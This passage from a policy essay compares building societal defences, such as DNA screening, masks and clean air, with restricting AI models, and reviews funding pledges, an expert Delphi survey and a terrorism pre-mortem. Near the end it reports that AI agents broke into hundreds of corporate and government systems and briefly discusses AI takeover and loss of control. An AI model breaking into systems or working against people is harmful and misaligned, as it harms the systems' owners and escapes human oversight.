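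Controlling the most dangerous data may be more practical. Guerra notes that drug companies already keep much of their data and many of their tools private, and is more concerned about those that universities and research institutes publish. She suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most relevant to misuse. This would make it harder to train better tools for designing pathogens. It would also slow down some researchers, and it wouldn't remove copies of the data that people already have.

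Restricting general-purpose models can still reduce the danger from open design tools. A novice may not know which tool to use, how to run it or whether its output makes sense, and a capable AI agent could help with all three. Withholding that help would not stop experts who can already use the tools, but there are far fewer experts than novices.

No federal rule requires American developers to assess biological risks before they release a model, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. A rule that covered only the largest language models would miss most design tools, but one based on what a model can do would cover both.

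### Which defences could be ready in time

The lag in biology has not yet been measured. If it is similar to the four to seven months for hacking, few of these defences could be finished within that time after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. The timings below are rough, and some are my estimates from the evidence above.

| Defence | What could be done within months | What would take years |
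|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Updating software to catch redesigned sequences | Covering private buyers, foreign suppliers and old machines |
| Materials and services | Enforcing existing controls more strictly | Combining warning signs from many suppliers |
| Detection | Sampling at more sites | A network that reliably catches a silent outbreak early |
| Masks | Ordering them and planning deliveries | A stockpile for most of the population |
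| Clean air | Testing improvised methods | Installing filters or ultraviolet light widely |
| Vaccines and drugs | Making a vaccine for a suitable virus, at best | Medicines that work against many pathogens |

Defenders could therefore make good use of a short buffer, especially if a government had already arranged the contracts. But the defences that would help most against a new pathogen are mostly in the right-hand column. Snyder-Beattie's plan has an ambitious target of two and a half years, which is still more than four times as long as a seven-month lag.

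### Whether biology justifies tighter restrictions

Biological defences are slow to build, which is a good reason to restrict AI more tightly in biology than in cybersecurity. A few extra months of restriction also do less harm to society in biology, because far fewer people need detailed help with making dangerous viruses than need help finding flaws in software. Developers can also filter this knowledge out of a language model cheaply, with little effect on its other abilities.

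There is also some evidence that restraint can work before a biological technology exists. Most of the scientists who had wanted to create mirror bacteria now oppose doing so, and Snyder-Beattie thinks this has reduced the risk by a factor of two to four. Making them might cost $500 million and would require exceptional scientists, so even a few people could lower the risk by refusing. Restraint is much harder to achieve with a design tool that thousands of people have already downloaded.

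Restrictions can also hold back defenders. Moulange complained in 2025 that many colleagues working on pandemic preparedness had yet to benefit from any special programme at the major AI companies, although OpenAI had said it would work to give vetted institutions its most helpful models. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses slightly inconveniences most people but seriously hinders someone developing a vaccine. Staged access could work well here, because the scientists who need the unrestricted version are few enough to vet.

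The evidence supports withholding a narrow set of biological abilities for longer than hacking abilities, and not publishing the weights of models with those biological abilities until defences improve. It doesn't support restricting AI for biology in general, because that would slow the development of vaccines and drugs defenders need. Restrictions also can't make up for starting to build defences late. If governments wait for proof that a model can help a novice start a pandemic before they order masks, they will probably be ordering them at the same time as everyone else.

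## Where money, research and expert opinion stand

Someone has to pay for masks, air filters and vaccine factories years before anyone needs them. Critics say AI safety has put too little effort into such defences and too much into controlling models. In a careful version of this criticism, Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people working on the risks of fairly modest AI systems do a lot to help society adapt, but that work on more advanced systems mostly tries to change what the models can do and who can use them. They offered this as an observation and didn't count papers or grants.

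### What would count as neglect

Evidence on the balance between the two strategies could come from grants, research agendas, company safety frameworks, laws and staff numbers. The share of spending is a poor test for AI because the strategies cost such different amounts. Filtering dangerous biology out of the *Deep Ignorance* models' training data added less than 1% to the computing needed, while masks for essential workers in the United States would cost about $300 million. A government that paid for both would spend nearly all of the money on resilience, even if it had neglected every other defence. For the same reason, climate policy, where about 27% of finance goes to adaptation, is a poor benchmark for AI spending.

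Some valuable defensive work clearly lacks money or people. In 2025, when Snyder-Beattie described improvised ways to clean the air in homes, nobody was working on them full-time. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesis machines. Hiring one person would have changed either situation, so a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation.

The way grants are labelled also makes it hard to measure how neglected resilience is. Open Philanthropy, which paid for Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme, also funded a lot of AI safety research. Some of the people most worried about AI were therefore already paying for biological defences, but a count of AI safety grants would miss that money.

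### Research, company plans and laws

The charge is most convincing for research and company plans. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* describes risk assessments as relying heavily on model tests, with only limited analysis of how harm might happen. Other researchers call this the "context gap", because such tests leave out the society where people will use the model. Microsoft and Google DeepMind have both acknowledged that harm depends on these social conditions.

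Outside scrutiny is similarly lopsided. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that well-known scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grade the companies that build frontier models. Far fewer people study the companies that turn those models into products. Bengio and colleagues give resilience only eight of their roughly 50 pages on managing risk. Page count is a crude measure, though, and they may have written less because there is so little evidence.

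Laws are more mixed. The US government has put a lot of effort into chip controls, which serve nonproliferation, but in biology its policy has done more for resilience. It has a policy on screening DNA orders but no rule requiring developers to assess a model's biological risks before release.

Some rules help both strategies. Companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a European code of practice that commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Regulators can use the reports to supervise developers, and defenders can use them to decide what to prepare for.

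### Money promised for resilience

The largest commitment comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). OpenAI describes the $1 billion as a minimum and says it will cover four areas, including resilience.

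| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, long-term commitment | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million, and another $50 million for 2026 | Community organisations |
| Anthropic, first phase of Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations | Finding and repairing software flaws |
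| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| UK AISI | Up to £4 million | Projects that protect societal systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Work such as marking AI-generated media and educating the public |

These amounts can't simply be added up, partly because the $1 billion includes early spending towards the $25 billion. They also cover very different things. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, which can spend it however they like. These grants may help people cope with economic change, but they will do little to stop cyberattacks or pandemics.

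The OpenAI Foundation's plans for biology are much closer to what defenders need. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* prioritises defences that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. Snyder-Beattie's plan lists much the same defences.

The money's effect will depend on how the Foundation divides it and how quickly it spends it. Even if a full $1 billion counted towards the long-term commitment, it would be only 4% of the total. But a small share could still matter. A fifth of the $1 billion would give resilience $200 million, more than the $122 million that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had for enforcing all export controls.

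Bengio and colleagues call the known investments in resilience small relative to overall investment in AI. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for infrastructure over four years. But spending on AI safety might also be small relative to these sums. To test directly whether resilience is neglected, researchers would need to know what companies spend on safeguards and on testing their models. That would be hard to work out even from a company's accounts, because developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the same training that makes it useful.

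Government spending is also hard to classify. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding a project to translate old software into a programming language that prevents a common type of security flaw. The project would help protect against AI-assisted hackers, but it would be worth doing even without them.

### Measuring preparedness

Spending doesn't show whether a society has become safer. Bengio and colleagues describe some resilience efforts, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, as fairly mature, and others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, as still at an early stage. They also found little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harm involving AI.

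One defence can fail because another is missing. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with plenty of masks could similarly be short of staff if its nurses had none to wear on the way to work.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* would measure a country's preparedness with three groups of indicators. For a biological attack, they might include:

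- **Vulnerability:** how healthy the population is, how densely people live, and whether extremist groups are active.
- **Coping capacity:** how much medicine the country has stockpiled, and how many emergency workers have relevant training.
- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures, such as screening DNA orders and planning for health emergencies.

For hacking, one useful indicator is how quickly organisations install security fixes. Other indicators are weaker. For example, the framework suggests estimating the supply of security professionals from the number of people who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but most programmers aren't security specialists.

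A trial assessment of Australia found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could be used for weapons, and the government's own cybersecurity. It didn't produce an overall score, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no standard for what counts as prepared. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can show that one country is better prepared than another even when neither is ready.

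The framework also measures preparedness at a single moment, but what matters for an adaptation buffer is how quickly a country can improve. Suppose one country has five million masks and no factory, while another has one million masks and can make a million more each day. The first country looks better prepared today, but the second will have more masks within a week.

Simons and colleagues adapted the framework in August 2026 to assess companies that supply AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out tasks using other software. A company adds to society's vulnerability when people come to depend on its agents, especially in critical infrastructure. It can improve coping capacity by giving customers tools that show when an agent has gone wrong, and adaptive capacity by looking for failures in advance and publishing what it learns. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's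 public documents. Such documents show only what a company has chosen to publish, and an outsider would still need to check whether the tools work.

They also warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword. Technology companies have used the term when promoting their charitable work and opposing regulation, and it can shift responsibility from the companies that create a danger to the people exposed to it. This is a reasonable concern about the OpenAI Foundation's grants, because the Foundation controls a company whose models can help hackers. The masks it pays for would still work, but they wouldn't make up for careless releases.

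### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about these dangers in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

The experts considered 24 risks, but estimated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each. For every risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks and once assuming that governments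 and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI systems pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |

The first row covers misuse as well as mass harm from AI systems that malfunction or pursue goals of their own. The second row is closer to misuse alone.

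These very high estimates may well be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments are only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although those were for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

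A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks isn't a forecast of mass death. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the answers into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the experts never estimated the combined risk and several catastrophes could have the same cause. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody took new measures. Those answers would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>) if the risks were independent.

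The specialists in the survey expected practical measures to reduce the danger by a little under half. The survey described these measures so briefly that one expert may have imagined a ban on open-weight models and another a large stockpile of vaccines. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the results don't favour either strategy.

The experts gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models, and much less to the public, whom they considered among the most vulnerable. Some argued that intervening early, with the developers, is most effective. That supports safeguards and careful release decisions, but governments can also meet their responsibility by paying for defences.

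### Predicting the first attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a terrorist attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what could have caused it. The paper ends with two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might happen.

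In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Stephen Casper thinks it is fairly easy to predict that a major attack using AI would involve biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already worry about most. A major attack here means one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. Casper expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

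Investigators could check the first expectation soon after an attack. The second is harder to test, because any closed model that helped a terrorist would look poorly safeguarded afterwards. Testing it would require a standard for good safeguards set before the attack.

The damage threshold is also low for hacking. Past computer worms have done billions of dollars in damage, so a terrorist could cross the threshold with one without hurting anyone. A first "major" attack might therefore be weak evidence about the danger of a pandemic.

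Predictions like these can be more useful than a general warning because events could prove them wrong. Casper hopes the study will help prevent an attack, or at least lead to a better-informed debate after one. But predictions about how an attack would happen don't show how likely it is, and one attack would be a very small sample. If the attacker used an open-weight model, advocates of nonproliferation would say that nobody should have published it, advocates of resilience would say that society should have prepared for its publication, and both could be right.

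### Why resilience might get less attention

The claim that resilience is neglected is well supported for research and company planning. It is weaker for funding now that the OpenAI Foundation has made its pledge, and it doesn't fit US policy on biology very well. Where resilience gets less attention, there are several possible reasons besides poor judgement.

One possible reason for the imbalance is that the benefits of resilience are spread across many people. Suppose a security improvement costs $10 million and would save 1,000 hospitals $50,000 each, or $50 million in total. No single hospital would pay $10 million to save $50,000. Bengio and colleagues say this kind of problem leads to underinvestment. Governments could pay for the improvement themselves, promise to buy it once someone develops it, or make companies liable for more of the harm. If this is the main reason for the imbalance,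 AI safety researchers can't fix it by changing their research agendas, though they could argue for public funding.

Restricting models has a similar problem, because a developer that holds back a profitable model loses revenue while everyone else shares the benefit. But restriction needs far fewer decisions. One letter from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to shut off two models within hours, while the White House issued its DNA screening policy 15 months late. It made sense for a small group of advocates to concentrate on a few companies when only those companies could build dangerous models, but it makes less sense as more developers catch up.

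Expertise probably also affects what researchers work on. Someone who has spent years studying neural networks knows how to test a model, but not how to look for viruses in sewage. Lack of expertise is a poor excuse for a foundation or a government, which can hire different experts.

Some AI safety researchers also worry mainly about AI takeover, a concern Toner found behind many arguments for nonproliferation. These researchers may think that stockpiling masks does little to address that risk. But this can't explain the priorities of everyone who works on AI risk, since the experts in the Delphi study considered a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at least as likely as one from AI systems pursuing unintended goals.

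Some resilience measures could also help with loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues discuss ways to adapt if people gradually hand over too many decisions to AI. Bengio and colleagues give the example of keeping people involved in critical services so that the services still work when an AI system fails. Such measures may not stop a system that is much more capable than people and deliberately works against them.

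Better computer security could help before AI reaches that point. Pazzanese reports that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. Fixing a security flaw keeps out both AI agents acting on their own and criminals using them, so even someone who cares only about AI takeover has a reason to pay for the fix.
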